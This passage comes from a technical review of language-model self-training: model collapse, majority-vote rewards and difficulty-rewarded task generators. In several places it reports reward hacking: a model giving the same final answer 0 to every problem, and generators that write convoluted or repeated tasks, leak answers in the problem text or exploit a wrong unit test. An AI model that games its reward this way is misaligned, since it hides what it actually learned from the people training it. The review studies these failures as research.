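The sum converges because each new batch is a smaller share of the data and the error depends on the square of that share. If E is 0.1, the hundredth model has an error of 10 with replacement and 0.163 with accumulation. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (Dey and Donoho, 2024) extended the bound to a large family of statistical models.

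A larger dataset alone would not have had this effect. If round i discards the old data but generates i times as many examples, the new noise adds E/i instead of E/i². The error is 5.2E after 100 rounds and grows without limit, though only logarithmically. Increasing the sample size faster can limit the error. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) calculates that when a model estimates a mean, doubling the synthetic sample each round limits the squared error to twice that of the real data alone.

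In the regression, accumulation bounds the squared error but can still make it 64 per cent higher than that of the first model, which was trained only on real data. In an experiment with generated faces, Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that the error still rose slowly and that details such as glasses disappeared. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulation prevents collapse for maximum-likelihood models under standard assumptions, but constructs artificial cases without those assumptions where collapse is arbitrarily fast.

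### What people mean by "model collapse"

Part of the dispute is about what "collapse" means. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers, including any increase in error on real data, an error that grows without bound, vanishing variance, and the loss of rare cases. Two groups disagreed about the same graph, in which an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. One group called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues said the model had avoided collapse because the error had stopped rising.

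*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) uses a stricter standard than bounded error and concludes that collapse persists unless the synthetic share of the training data vanishes. Turgeman and Tirer seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They add some new real data in every round, without labeling which examples are real, and prove that a normal model converges to the truth for any fixed real share above zero. The results are compatible if the quality of the synthetic data is fixed in the first paper, because a constant share of equally flawed data leaves a constant bias. Turgeman and Tirer's generator improves as real data accumulate.

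Convergence can be extremely slow, however. When generated data make up less than half of each new batch, the squared error of the estimated mean falls in proportion to 1/(amount of data), just as with purely real data. Above half, with a generated share α, it falls in proportion to

1/(amount of data)²⁽¹⁻ᵅ⁾

Halving the error then takes 32 times as much data at α = 0.9, and 10¹⁵ times as much at α = 0.99. Turgeman and Tirer also retrained an image generator on small photographs. Every later model beat the first at every share of real data they tried, but at low shares the improvement eventually stopped, which the theory does not predict.

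Schaeffer and colleagues expect models trained on the web to lose rare cases but not suffer runaway error. They calculate that the expected number of rounds before *total* collapse, when only one outcome remains, is proportional to the amount of data times its entropy (a measure of variety). With roughly a quadrillion tokens of public text, trillions of models could be trained before that happened. A curriculum that retrains its generator on 2,000 problems per round would be expected to reach total collapse in far fewer rounds, and it would lose rare kinds of problem long before then.

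### Mixtures and recent models

Most measurements of mixing ratios cover a single round of training. For *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 language models of up to 3 billion parameters. With large data budgets, models trained on one third rephrased web pages and two thirds ordinary ones reached the same error five to ten times faster than models trained on ordinary pages alone. Training on rephrased pages alone was no faster than training on ordinary ones. Newly written "textbooks" were worse than web pages when used alone or as two thirds of the mixture, but a one-third share helped after about 20 billion tokens.

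Other studies suggest lower limits. *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) found performance within 3 per cent of the baseline when up to 20 per cent of the data was synthetic, and 8 to 15 per cent worse when the share exceeded 30 per cent. Mathematics and code were among the most sensitive tasks. In *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), the best share was about 12.5 per cent for a 3-billion-parameter model and 25 per cent for a 6-billion-parameter model. Both studies suggest that larger models tolerate more synthetic data, but Kang and colleagues found them slightly less tolerant, and *Strong Model Collapse* predicts that they can degrade more. The safe share evidently depends on how the data is generated, so no single percentage applies to every generator.

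A technical detail can cause what looks like collapse. In *Break Step*, Liu and Han (2026) repeatedly fine-tuned models of 1 to 4 billion parameters on 2,100 texts that the models had generated. In one model, the proportion of distinct four-word sequences fell from 0.98 to 0.15 in three rounds because the random seed was fixed. The sampling software used the same random draws for every text in a batch, so it picked certain words at the same positions in unrelated texts. Training made those words more probable, and the same draws favoured them again in the next round. Changing the seed each round kept the proportion at 0.95.

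When each text was generated with a separate seed, five of the eight models drifted only slowly. The other three became incoherent within three rounds even though their diversity scores stayed high, so counting distinct phrases isn't a sufficient test. The seed doesn't explain the *Nature* result either, because that result came from beam search, which makes no random draws.

### When a curriculum also selects

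A larger sample slows sampling drift but not Goodhart drift. Sampling drift comes from random error, so repeated runs lose different things. Goodhart drift comes from selection, which pushes every run towards examples that score well on the proxy. Keeping the better-scoring half of a normal distribution cuts the variance of the scores to 36 per cent of its original value in a single round, even with unlimited data. Sampling error alone takes about 100 rounds to do that with 100 examples per round.

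*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses repeated selection without sampling error. In its model, an image service offers several pictures and the user keeps one, with better-liked pictures more likely to be kept. If the user chooses from a very large number, each round multiplies the probability of an output with reward r by eʳ and rescales. After t rounds the factor is eᵗʳ, which gives exactly the optimal distribution for reward training with a KL penalty of weight 1/t. Each further round is therefore equivalent to weakening the penalty, and the expected reward rises until only the highest-scoring outputs remain. Adding real data in every round keeps the model within a bounded distance of the original.

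A curriculum that filters its own problems combines the two effects. Suppose 30 of 1,000 generated problems are about geometry, and a filter keeps 50 problems regardless of topic. The chance that no geometry problem survives is about 21 per cent. If the filter is half as likely to accept a geometry problem, perhaps because the learner's solve rate on geometry is too low, the chance rises to about 47 per cent. If none survives, a generator trained only on the kept problems has no geometry examples to learn from, and correcting the filter later won't restore them.

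Selection doesn't reliably preserve rare but valuable material. If a solution method appears once in a large sample and the filter favours it by 10 per cent in every round, it still disappears in about 82 per cent of runs. Checking answers with an outside program can remove errors but cannot restore a missing kind of problem. Rewarding a model for agreeing with its own majority answer also selects for whatever is already common.

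## The model's majority answer as the reward

Marking a learner's answers normally takes an answer key, a test program or a proof checker, and a problem that a model has just written may come with none of these. A popular substitute is a vote among the learner's own answers:

1. The learner answers the problem 16 times.
2. A program extracts the final result from each answer and finds the most common one.
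3. Answers with that result get a reward of 1, and all others get 0.
4. A gradient step makes the rewarded answers more probable, and the next vote uses the updated learner.

Suppose seven of the 16 answers are 12, five are 15, and the other four are all different. The mean reward is 7/16, so each 12 gets a weight of 0.56 and every other answer gets −0.44. If the correct answer is 15, the vote pushes the learner towards a mistake, whereas an answer key would give each 15 a weight of 0.69 and every other answer −0.31.

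The method is attractive because the majority answer is often right when a single answer is not. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, tested Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open-weight model, on the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500, a standard mathematics benchmark. A single answer was right 18.5 per cent of the time, while the most common of 64 answers was right 50.3 per cent of the time. A model that learned to give its majority answer at the first attempt would gain more than 30 percentage points without anyone supplying a solution.

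A majority vote can be wrong because the sample of answers is unlucky or because the learner favours a wrong answer. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* that sampling more answers helps only with bad luck. Suppose a problem has two possible results. If the learner is right 60 per cent of the time, the vote is right in about 80 per cent of cases with 17 answers and 95 per cent with 65. If the learner is right 40 per cent of the time, the vote is wrong at those same rates.

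Other methods skip the vote and reward confidence directly. *Self-certainty* measures how far the model's probabilities for the next token are from being equal. Entropy rewards favour low uncertainty about the next token, and probability rewards favour answers with a high overall probability under the model. These measures have side effects. For example, probability rewards favour short answers, because the probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If every token has probability 0.9, a 50-token answer is about 190 times as probable as a 100-token one.

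He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, compared five rewards of these kinds on one small model. The probability reward led to very short answers, and the entropy rewards led to repetitive text. Self-certainty and the majority vote degraded most slowly.

### Agreement without correctness

On a single problem, the vote strengthens whatever the model already prefers. Let p be the majority answer's share of the model's answers, and suppose training includes a KL penalty with weight λ. The ideal solution given earlier multiplies the probability of each rewarded answer by e^(1/λ) before rescaling, so

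new p/(1 − p) = e^(1/λ) × old p/(1 − p)

With λ = 1, a majority share of 40 per cent becomes 64 per cent after one round, 83 after two and 93 after three. Real gradient steps move the share in the same direction, but only part of the way. He and colleagues conclude that if the majority answer stays the same, training converges on it whether it is right or wrong. They also trained a model on 25 problems, one at a time, with an entropy reward. In 22 cases, the model's most likely answer became even more likely. In the other three, the answer changed, twice from wrong to right and once from right to wrong.

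An easier way to get the full reward across many problems is to give the same answer to all of them. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen et al., 2026) shows Qwen2.5-3B doing this after training on science questions. Asked how to prepare a sugar solution, the model correctly worked out that it needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave its final answer as 0. On a question about a spinning wheel, it derived the correct formula for the maximum speed and again answered 0. Both answers received a reward of 1 because all the other attempts also ended in 0.

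This state is hard to leave because 16 matching answers all get a weight of zero. An answer key would also give them zero weight, since all 16 are wrong.

### Gains followed by collapse

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three collections of problems, rewarding answers that matched the majority vote among 32 sampled answers. They tested the model on separate competition problems. With each collection, its peak accuracy was about double its starting accuracy. With two of them, the peak matched the result of training with the true answers.

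The third collection, DAPO, contains 17,398 harder problems. Training on the majority answer at first raised accuracy as fast as training on true answers, but accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply, while training on true answers kept improving it slowly. As accuracy fell, the reward and the KL divergence from the original model both jumped suddenly. By then the model was writing essentially random tokens followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. Training on one of the easier collections led to a similar collapse after more than two passes through the data.

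Shafayat and colleagues also tried fixing the labels in advance. They had the original model vote once on each problem, then trained against the stored answers. Training was much more stable and led to about the same accuracy. With fixed labels, the learner can't raise its score by changing what counts as correct. For example, answering 0 to everything earns a reward only on problems where the original majority answer was 0.

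Tuning the training settings does not seem to remove the problem. He et al. varied the sampling temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of answers, and nearly every setting eventually led to a decline. Their most stable combination lasted about 1,000 steps.

Wang and colleagues report an extreme case. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the 30 problems of AIME25, the 2025 edition of the American school contest, and tested it on the same problems. The share of answers agreeing with the majority approached 100 per cent, while accuracy fell from 0.8 per cent to zero. The run shows how little agreement can reveal about correctness, but the drop in accuracy was small, and the majority answers were almost all wrong from the beginning.

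Their full results are more favourable to the vote. Across five models and six benchmarks, plain majority-vote training on the test questions improved accuracy in 23 of 30 cases, reduced it in four and collapsed in three. Training on an entropy reward collapsed in 11. These figures include late declines, because Wang and colleagues report the final model in each run, not the best one along the way. *From the Inside Out* (2026) describes a milder failure, in which Qwen2.5-7B's agreement on the 2024 contest rose much faster than under training with true answers, but its accuracy did not benefit.

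### Which models and subjects

Most of the early successes involved Qwen models and mathematics. In April 2026, Rahman and colleagues published a broader comparison of Qwen and Llama models on mathematics, science and graph puzzles. With majority voting as the reward, only the mathematics-specialised Qwen model improved and kept its gains, on both mathematics and science. A general-purpose Qwen model improved on science for a while and then collapsed. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse at mathematics while its training reward rose. Using self-certainty as the reward eventually led to collapse in every setting.

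The cause appears to be the models' earlier training, not the Llama design. Rahman and colleagues first trained the base version of the same Llama model on 43,500 worked solutions that included the full reasoning. Rewarding the majority answer then improved the model, and the gain was larger if the model had been trained on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text before the solutions. When the reasoning was removed from the solutions, rewarding the majority answer did not produce this improvement, even with the extra mathematical text.

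He et al. likewise found that seven models differed greatly in how long they could train on their own majority answers before collapsing. In their comparison, the models that lasted longest also gained most from training on true answers. Training on majority answers therefore seems to work best for models that already know a good deal about the subject.

### How wrong labels can cancel

When He and colleagues trained a model on 32 problems whose majority answers were almost all wrong, it improved on two sets of competition problems outside the training set. This suggests that the votes do more than strengthen the model's existing preference on each problem, because if that were their only effect, wrong votes should be useless at best.

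Wilson and colleagues' explanation is that all problems share the same parameters, and each gradient step adds up the contributions of a whole batch. In the models they measured, with batches of 64 to 128 problems, a problem's own contribution accounted for less than 1 per cent of the change in the model's answers to it, and the rest came from the other problems. A wrong label therefore has little effect by itself, but many wrong labels can do harm if they push the parameters in the same direction.

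Let G be the step that true labels would produce on a batch, and H the step that majority votes produce. Any difference between them comes from problems with a wrong majority. Split H into a part along G and a part M at right angles to it:

H = (1 − β)G + M

The number β is the *shrinkage*, the fraction of the true-label step that the vote fails to deliver. M is the *misdirection*, and R = ‖M‖/‖G‖ is its relative size. The cosine of the angle between the two steps is

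(1 − β)/√((1 − β)² + R²)

Without misdirection, the cosine is 1 for any shrinkage below 100 per cent. Shrinkage only slows learning, as a smaller step size would, while misdirection changes what the model learns. For the gradient-alignment inequality, a high cosine here means only that the marking is sound, and the practice problems may still be the wrong ones.

How large M becomes depends on how vectors add. If B vectors have typical length s and their average alignment (roughly the average cosine between two of them) is ρ, the squared length of their sum is

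Bs²[1 + (B − 1)ρ]

The length of the sum grows only like √B when ρ is zero, because the vectors partly cancel, but it eventually grows in proportion to B when ρ is positive.

Proposition 2 of Wilson and colleagues applies this formula to both steps. Let ε be the fraction of problems with a wrong majority. Let s and ρ describe the individual problems' contributions to G, and let sₑ and ρₑ describe the sideways errors that wrong labels cause. Then

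R² = ε × (sₑ²/s²) × [1 + (εB − 1)ρₑ]/[1 + (B − 1)ρ]

If the errors have no common direction (ρₑ = 0) but the true contributions do, misdirection shrinks towards zero as the batch grows, however many labels are wrong. If the errors do share a direction, R never falls below about ε(sₑ/s)√(ρₑ/ρ), however large the batch.

For example, suppose half the labels are wrong, errors and true contributions are equally long, and ρ is 0.02. If the errors are unrelated to one another, R is 0.29 for a batch of 256 problems and 0.10 for a batch of 2,560. If the errors are as well aligned with one another as the true contributions are, R is 0.54 for the smaller batch and 0.50 for the larger.

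Random mistakes in marking are the simplest case of unrelated errors. Suppose a faulty grader flips each reward with probability ε, independently of everything else. At ε = 0.3, a correct answer receives an average reward of 0.7 and a wrong answer 0.3. The gap between them is 0.4 instead of 1. Subtracting the mean reward removes what the two have in common, so the expected step is

(1 − 2ε)G = 0.4G

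When 30 per cent of the rewards are wrong, the expected step points in the same direction as it would with correct rewards, but is only 40 per cent as long. When half are wrong, the expected step is zero, and when more than half are wrong, it reverses. The wrong rewards also add noise to each step, but this noise is unrelated across problems, so it averages out over a large batch.

### Measurements on five models

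Proposition 2 holds for any model because it is a fact about adding vectors, but whether the errors of real majority votes share a direction has to be measured. Wilson and colleagues calculated the steps that different rewards would produce from the same sets of answers, using three Qwen and two Llama models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

Even two steps based on true labels differ if they come from different problems. Between two halves of a set of problems, the cosine for true labels ranged from 0.37 to 0.84, depending on the model and the number of problems. A fair test therefore asks whether votes on one half agree with true labels on the other half as closely as true labels do. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base the cosines were 0.834 and 0.842, and votes agreed with votes at 0.831. Dividing 0.834 by √(0.842 × 0.831) removes the effect of the limited sample and gives 0.997. On all five models this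 corrected cosine was between 0.99 and 1.02, and never distinguishable from 1. (Sampling error can push the estimate slightly above 1.)

The errors were no more aligned across problems than the steps from a random reward. In one batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 problems for which some answers were right. The batch's combined step still raised the probability of a correct answer on 82 per cent of those problems.

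These comparisons leave out 92 of the batch's 256 problems, those on which the answers were all right or all wrong, because true labels produce no step there. In actual training the vote still has an effect on many of them, and when all the answers are wrong, so is the vote. Including them raised R from 0.43 to 0.75, so a single batch of votes is noisier than the main figures indicate, although the corrected cosine remained indistinguishable from 1.

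Wilson and colleagues flipped the same share of true rewards in two ways to separate the effect of the number of errors from the effect of their pattern. One set of flips was random. The other marked the longest correct answers as wrong and the shortest incorrect answers as right. The table shows the corrected cosine with the true-label step for Qwen3-1.7B-Base.

| Rewards flipped | At random | By the length rule |
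|---|---|---|
| About 10 per cent | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| About 20 per cent | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 30 per cent | 1.04 | −0.13 |

At a 30 per cent error rate, the length rule turns the expected step slightly away from the true one, while random flips do not change its direction. This is the clearest evidence that the pattern of errors matters more than their number.

Confidence rewards favour the same kind of answer on every problem, so one would expect their errors to share a direction. After a correction for answer length, self-certainty's step had a cosine of 0.97 with the true-label step on this model, but only 0.76 to 0.79 on the two Llama models. An ordinary reward model scored 0.98, even though its errors were at least as well aligned across problems as those from the length rule. Perhaps much of its shared error lay along the true-label step, and so changed the step's size but not its direction.

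Rahman and colleagues replaced some of the true labels with the model's own most common wrong answer, and their results suggest that models differ in how well they tolerate wrong labels. Qwen models still improved at mathematics and science with up to 70 per cent of the labels wrong. Llama models did worse on those subjects once half the labels were wrong, as did Qwen models on graph puzzles. The errors in those cases may have had more in common, but the study did not measure their directions.

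### From one step to a whole run

Wilson and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice on the same sequence of problems, once with true labels and once with majority votes as labels. At the start, the majority was right on only about a third of the training problems. After 20 training steps, the update computed from votes on a batch still pointed only 14 degrees away from the update computed from true labels, and its component in that direction was 98 per cent as long as the true-label update.

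The two models still ended up different. On MATH-500, single-answer accuracy rose by 23.7 points for the model trained on majority votes and 26.2 for the one trained on true labels. The accuracy of the majority among 64 answers rose by only 2.6 points with votes, compared with 9.9 with true labels. Voting therefore produced about 90 per cent of the first gain but about a quarter of the second. It mainly taught the model to give its majority answer on the first attempt, and did much less to correct majority answers that were wrong.

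Training did correct some of the model's wrong majority answers. Of the 66 hardest problems on which the original majority was wrong, 13 had a correct majority after training, about three times as many as expected from resampling alone. The model had not trained on these problems, so what it learned from others must have carried over to them.

Small errors may also add up over time. The average cosine between errors across nine successive steps of the voting run was 0.030, compared with 0.400 for the true-label steps and 0.001 for a random reward. By the formula for sums, an alignment of 0.03 starts to dominate the accumulated error after about 33 steps. If the alignment stayed constant, the accumulated error after 400 steps of equal size would be 3.6 times as large as with unrelated errors. Nine steps are a weak basis for this projection, but they suggest that the errors are not fully independent.

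Wilson and colleagues trained for only 26 steps, or about 6,700 problems at 256 per step, and did not analyse what happened after the voting model's uncertainty began to rise sharply at about step 15. The runs of Shafayat and colleagues, at 16 problems per step, peaked on DAPO after roughly 6,400 to 9,600 problems. The models and settings differ, but the runs that support equivalence may have stopped at about the point where collapse would begin.

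Error coherence could plausibly explain the collapse. Suppose the answer 0 starts to win votes on a few unrelated problems. Training on those labels pushes the model towards answering 0 regardless of the question, so ρₑ rises, the errors stop cancelling, and 0 gets more votes in the next round. This would explain why early gains are followed by collapses, but nobody appears to have measured ρₑ during a collapse. If the explanation is right, ρₑ should rise before accuracy on other problems falls.

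Fixing the labels in advance would interrupt this loop, but current labels are better for the next step. Wilson and colleagues found that after 20 steps, votes from the original model delivered only 63 per cent of the true-label component, compared with 98 per cent for current votes, even though the two sets of labels were almost equally accurate. Longer runs by Shafayat and colleagues suggest that fixed labels are safer over hundreds of steps.

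Wilson and colleagues expect the vote to fail when a model has a widespread misconception or sees the same problems repeatedly. The first follows directly from the theory. If a model always forgets to convert degrees to radians, its wrong majority answers all reinforce that mistake, and no batch size will average it out.

The evidence on repetition is less clear. He et al. trained for 600 steps on collections of different sizes. Training remained stable when the model saw the same 32 problems 600 times each, but it collapsed with collections of 512 problems or more. One of these was so large that the model saw most problems only once. This is probably because the model soon agrees with itself on every problem in a small collection, so the weights become zero and training effectively stops before the model has changed much. A large collection keeps supplying problems on which the model's answers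 differ, and a habit such as always answering 0 raises agreement on all of them.

However, using a small collection does not protect the model's accuracy on the problems in it. The AIME25 run used only 30 problems and still ended with the model agreeing on wrong answers. Training on the 32 problems with wrong majority answers ended the same way, and the improvement appeared only on other problems.

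The reward rose during all the collapses described here, so it can't be used to detect them. Shafayat and colleagues found that true answers to 1 per cent of DAPO, about 170 problems, were enough to choose a stopping point close to peak performance. *JURY-RL* (2026) uses an outside check throughout training. A vote proposes an answer, and a formal proof check determines whether that answer earns the reward. Without such a check, votes will tend to become less reliable as the curriculum produces harder problems.

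## Task generators rewarded for difficulty

Most systems that train a task generator reward it for writing harder problems, up to a point. The generator's score depends only on the learner's solve rate s, which is convenient because measuring s takes a few attempts at each generated task and no real tasks. Using the solve rate also makes sense as a minimum requirement, since a task that the learner always or never solves contributes nothing to a gradient step.

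### Solve rate and learning signal

If the learner makes N attempts at a task and each succeeds with probability s, the chance of a mixture of successes and failures is

1 − sᴺ − (1 − s)ᴺ

If a solver succeeds at a task with probability s, the chance that eight independent attempts include both a success and a failure is 99 per cent at s = 0.5 but only 8 per cent at s = 0.01 or s = 0.99.

The size of the weights also depends on s. A success has weight 1 − s and a failure has weight −s, so the average squared weight is

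s(1 − s)² + (1 − s)s² = s(1 − s)

Researchers call s(1 − s), where s is the solve rate, *learnability*. It is zero when s is 0 or 1, and it peaks at 0.25 when s is one half. Zeng and colleagues' rule for choosing problems is based on a bound on how much a small training step can change the solve rate, and learnability appears in that bound too.

Learnability therefore limits how much a training step can achieve on a task, but a step may achieve little even when learnability is high. The problems with coin-flip rewards described earlier had solve rates near one half, yet their average gradient was zero.

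Learnability works well as a criterion for choosing among existing questions. Foster and colleagues found that prioritizing highly learnable questions consistently improved final test accuracy and could cut the number of training steps needed by two thirds.

### Learnability and regret

In environment design, learnability replaced scores that researchers had treated as estimates of regret. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) examined two common estimates. One is the gap between the best reward the learner has ever earned on a level and the reward it predicts for itself. The other is how far its actual rewards exceed its predictions.

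They compared both estimates with success rates on 2,500 levels of a robot navigation simulator. The estimate based on the best past reward did not correlate with learnability, and rose slightly with the success rate. The estimate based on better-than-predicted rewards correlated weakly with learnability, but was so noisy that mastered levels often scored highly. The robot therefore spent much of its training on levels it could already solve. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the robot, which sees little of its surroundings, predicts its own rewards badly.

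Their replacement tries 5,000 random levels by default, keeps the 1,000 with the highest s(1 − s), and draws half of the training levels from these. It beat the established methods in four environments. Exact regret also worked well in settings simple enough to calculate it, so the problem was the regret estimates.

When a success earns 1 and a failure earns 0, the best achievable reward on a solvable task is 1, so the regret is 1 − s, where s is the solve rate. On an impossible task, the regret is 0. Nobody knows which unsolved tasks are impossible, but treating them all as impossible gives a reward of 1 − s for tasks with at least one success and 0 for the rest. This is a popular reward for task generators.

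### Three self-play loops

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses this reward to train one language model both to write programming puzzles and to solve them. The model writes a program and an input, and Python runs the program to find the output. The model then has to supply a missing piece: the output, an input that produces it, or a program that fits several examples. Python checks the answer, so the model does not label its own answers as right or wrong.

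Training started from a single program that returns its input, but a 7-billion-parameter coding model improved its average score from 23.9 to 39.1 on six mathematics benchmarks and from 56.6 to 61.6 on three coding benchmarks.

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, apply the idea to mathematics questions without any outside check. They start with two copies of a model and repeat three steps:

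1. The generator trains for five steps. The learner answers each new question ten times, and s is the share of answers that match the majority. The reward is highest at s = 0.5, with a deduction for questions that resemble others in the batch.
2. The generator writes 8,000 questions, and a filter keeps those on which three to seven of the ten answers agree.
3. The learner trains on these questions for 15 steps, with its own majority answers as labels.

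After three rounds, the average mathematics score of Qwen3-4B-Base had risen from 42.6 to 49.1. Questions from an untrained generator raised it only to 45.0, so training the generator helped. A fourth round reduced the score to 46.5.

*Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) gives the task generator only a topic, such as algebra word problems. The generator receives a reward of 1 if some but not all of the learner's answers match the majority answer, and 0 otherwise. A 3-billion-parameter model improved from 79.1 to 94.8 per cent on three-digit multiplication and from 44 to 60 per cent on linear equations. A baseline trained with only a format reward reached 82.6 and 55.3 per cent, so most of the gain on equations may have come from better-formatted answers.

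All these rewards are zero at s = 1, but they favour different tasks in between.

| Reward | s = 1/8 | s = 1/2 | s = 7/8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − s | 0.875 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| s(1 − s) | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| 2 × the smaller of s and 1 − s (R-Zero) | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 1 if some but not all attempts succeed | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Zhao and colleagues describe their reward as highest for tasks of moderate difficulty, although 1 − s is largest for a task with a single success. Sampling partly reconciles the two. If the true solve rate is p and the learner makes n attempts, a very hard task often has no successes and earns nothing, so the expected reward is

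(1 − p) − (1 − p)ⁿ

The generator's expected reward peaks at a solve rate of 0.26 with eight attempts per task, and at 0.06 with 64 attempts. Using more attempts to measure the solve rate therefore also makes the curriculum harder.

Huang and colleagues offer a theoretical reason for aiming at one half. They use the KL divergence between the current learner and the optimal policy as a measure of how much there is to learn, and give s(1 − s)/(2λ²) as a lower bound, where λ controls the strength of regularisation. If the optimal policy is the ideal solution under a KL penalty of weight λ, the exact divergence is

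log(1 − s + s·e^(1/λ)) − s/λ

The supposed bound only approximates the exact divergence, and does so well only when λ is large. At λ = 0.01, the KL weight in their experiments, the exact divergence is largest for questions that the learner solves 1 per cent of the time. The argument from the size of the weights is a better reason to prefer a solve rate of one half.

### What the solve rate leaves out

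Two tasks that the learner solves half the time can differ completely in value, because learnability doesn't measure whether a task's gradient points the same way as the target's. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) raises this objection to R-Zero's reward in work on models that use tools to examine images. The reward measures how uncertain the learner is, but not whether a question requires a tool or would improve the learner's tool use.

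A learner may solve a task half the time because it has partly learned a skill, because the question has two equally natural readings, or because the task is long. A learner that gets each easy step right 99 per cent of the time completes a 69-step task half the time. Adding steps is probably easier for a generator than finding a half-learned skill. In one of Chen and colleagues' runs, the generator went from posing 563 + 247 − 189 to posing 384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111 within 20 training steps, although the test consisted of three-digit multiplication.

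The reward for programming tasks has a more specific loophole. The generator writes a problem with five unit tests and earns a reward of 1 if the learner's program passes some but not all of them. If one of the five tests is wrong, even a correct program passes only four, so the generator gets the full reward.

Difficulty rewards do prevent trivial tasks. Liang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@1*, had a model rewrite existing problems without changing their answers, and at first rewarded any version that the learner solved at least once. The model could easily exploit this by putting hints or even the answer in the problem text. Liang and colleagues then rewarded only versions with a moderate solve rate. This removes the reward for giving away the answer, but it doesn't prevent problems that are difficult because they are badly written.

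Badly written tasks do more harm when a generator trains on the reward than when a program selects tasks from an existing collection. Suppose 1 per cent of a generator's tasks are convoluted and receive a reward of 0.6, while the rest receive 0.3. With a KL penalty of weight 0.05, the optimal generator makes each convoluted task e⁶, or about 400, times as likely relative to the others, which raises their share from 1 to about 80 per cent.

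A generator can also keep earning the reward by repeating one task of the right difficulty. When Huang and colleagues removed the penalty for similar questions, the mathematics average fell from 49.1 to 45.8. Sundaram and colleagues found that a generator rewarded for difficulty came to produce less varied tasks.

The average solve rate is an unreliable warning sign. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) points out that an average near one half, which looks ideal, can come from a mixture of tasks that the learner always solves and tasks that it never solves. Such a mixture provides no training signal.

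### Harder tasks, less accurate labels

Rewarding difficulty also makes the labels worse when they come from a majority vote. R-Zero's reward is highest when half of the learner's answers to a question agree. If the learner were perfectly calibrated, an answer it gave half the time would be right half the time, so half of the labels on such questions would be wrong.

Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o's answers to estimate the accuracy of the labels, which fell from 79 per cent in the first round to 69 in the second and 63 in the third. The questions did become harder, since the learner from the first round solved 59 per cent of the first set but only 47 per cent of the third. A separate check with Gemini as the judge gave lower figures, shown in the table below.

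In *AERO*, Gao, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured a similar decline. Their system samples 16 answers to each task and scores the task by the entropy of the results, divided by its maximum of 4 bits. It trains the generator to write tasks that score between 0.3 and 0.7. A task on which the answers split evenly between two results scores only 0.25, so the system treats it as already mastered. A task with four equally common results scores 0.5, in the middle of the range, though each result has only a quarter of the votes.

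AERO chooses its labels by having the model solve the problem again, not by the vote. For each of the two most common answers, it tells the model that the answer is wrong and asks for a new solution. If the two new solutions agree, their answer becomes the label. Otherwise, the learner does not train on the task. The table shows the percentage of correct labels. For AERO, a label counts as correct if it matches the answer from the model DeepSeek-R1.

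| Round | R-Zero, majority vote | AERO, majority vote | AERO, own check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.0 | 70.0 | 72.3 |
| 2 | 56.2 | 62.3 | 75.0 |
| 3 | 48.8 | 44.5 | 64.5 |
| 4 | 42.2 | 43.3 | 61.0 |
| 5 | – | 35.1 | 50.9 |

Over the same five rounds, the share of AERO's tasks in the desired difficulty range rose from 47.5 to 70.9 per cent. The curriculum was therefore improving by the generator's own measure while the accuracy of majority votes halved. AERO's check was more accurate than the vote in every round, although some of this advantage may come from discarding the tasks on which the new solutions disagreed. Replacing the check with majority voting lowered the best overall score from 48.5 to 46.9, still above the original model's 45.7.

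Wrong labels alone do not explain R-Zero's eventual decline. The 0.6-billion-parameter model began to get worse when about 71 per cent of its labels were right, while the 4-billion-parameter model was still improving at 49 per cent. Huang and colleagues suspect that training only on self-generated data also reduces variety and amplifies biases. Using one model for both roles gave worse results. Its mathematics score peaked after the first round, and by the third only 33 per cent of its labels were right.

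### Self-Guided Self-Play

A formal proof checker removes the labelling problem, so any remaining failure must come from the choice of tasks or the training method. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues used Lean to study what happens to generated tasks over a long run. They aimed to prove as many theorems as possible from a fixed set of 3,323, translated automatically into Lean from ordinary mathematics problems. They had removed theorems that were too easy or appeared to be false.

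Their method, Self-Guided Self-Play, adds a judge to the usual two roles. All three start from the same 7-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B. Each round works as follows:

1. For every theorem that the learner has not yet proved, the generator writes a simpler, related theorem.
2. The learner makes eight attempts at every original and generated theorem, and Lean checks the proofs.
3. The *guide* scores each generated theorem for its relevance to the unsolved one and for clarity.
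4. The learner trains on its correct proofs of theorems that it solved in at most half of its attempts, and the generator trains on a reward that combines difficulty with the guide's score.

The generator's reward is a product:

reward = difficulty × guide score

The difficulty factor is 1 − s, except that it is zero if no attempt succeeded or if s is in the top 30 per cent of the batch. The guide rates relevance from 0 to 5 and the complexity of the conclusion from 0 to 4, and notes whether any premises are redundant. Its score is

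relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 if no premise is redundant)

with a minimum of zero. If complexity is 3 or 4, the score is zero regardless of the rest.

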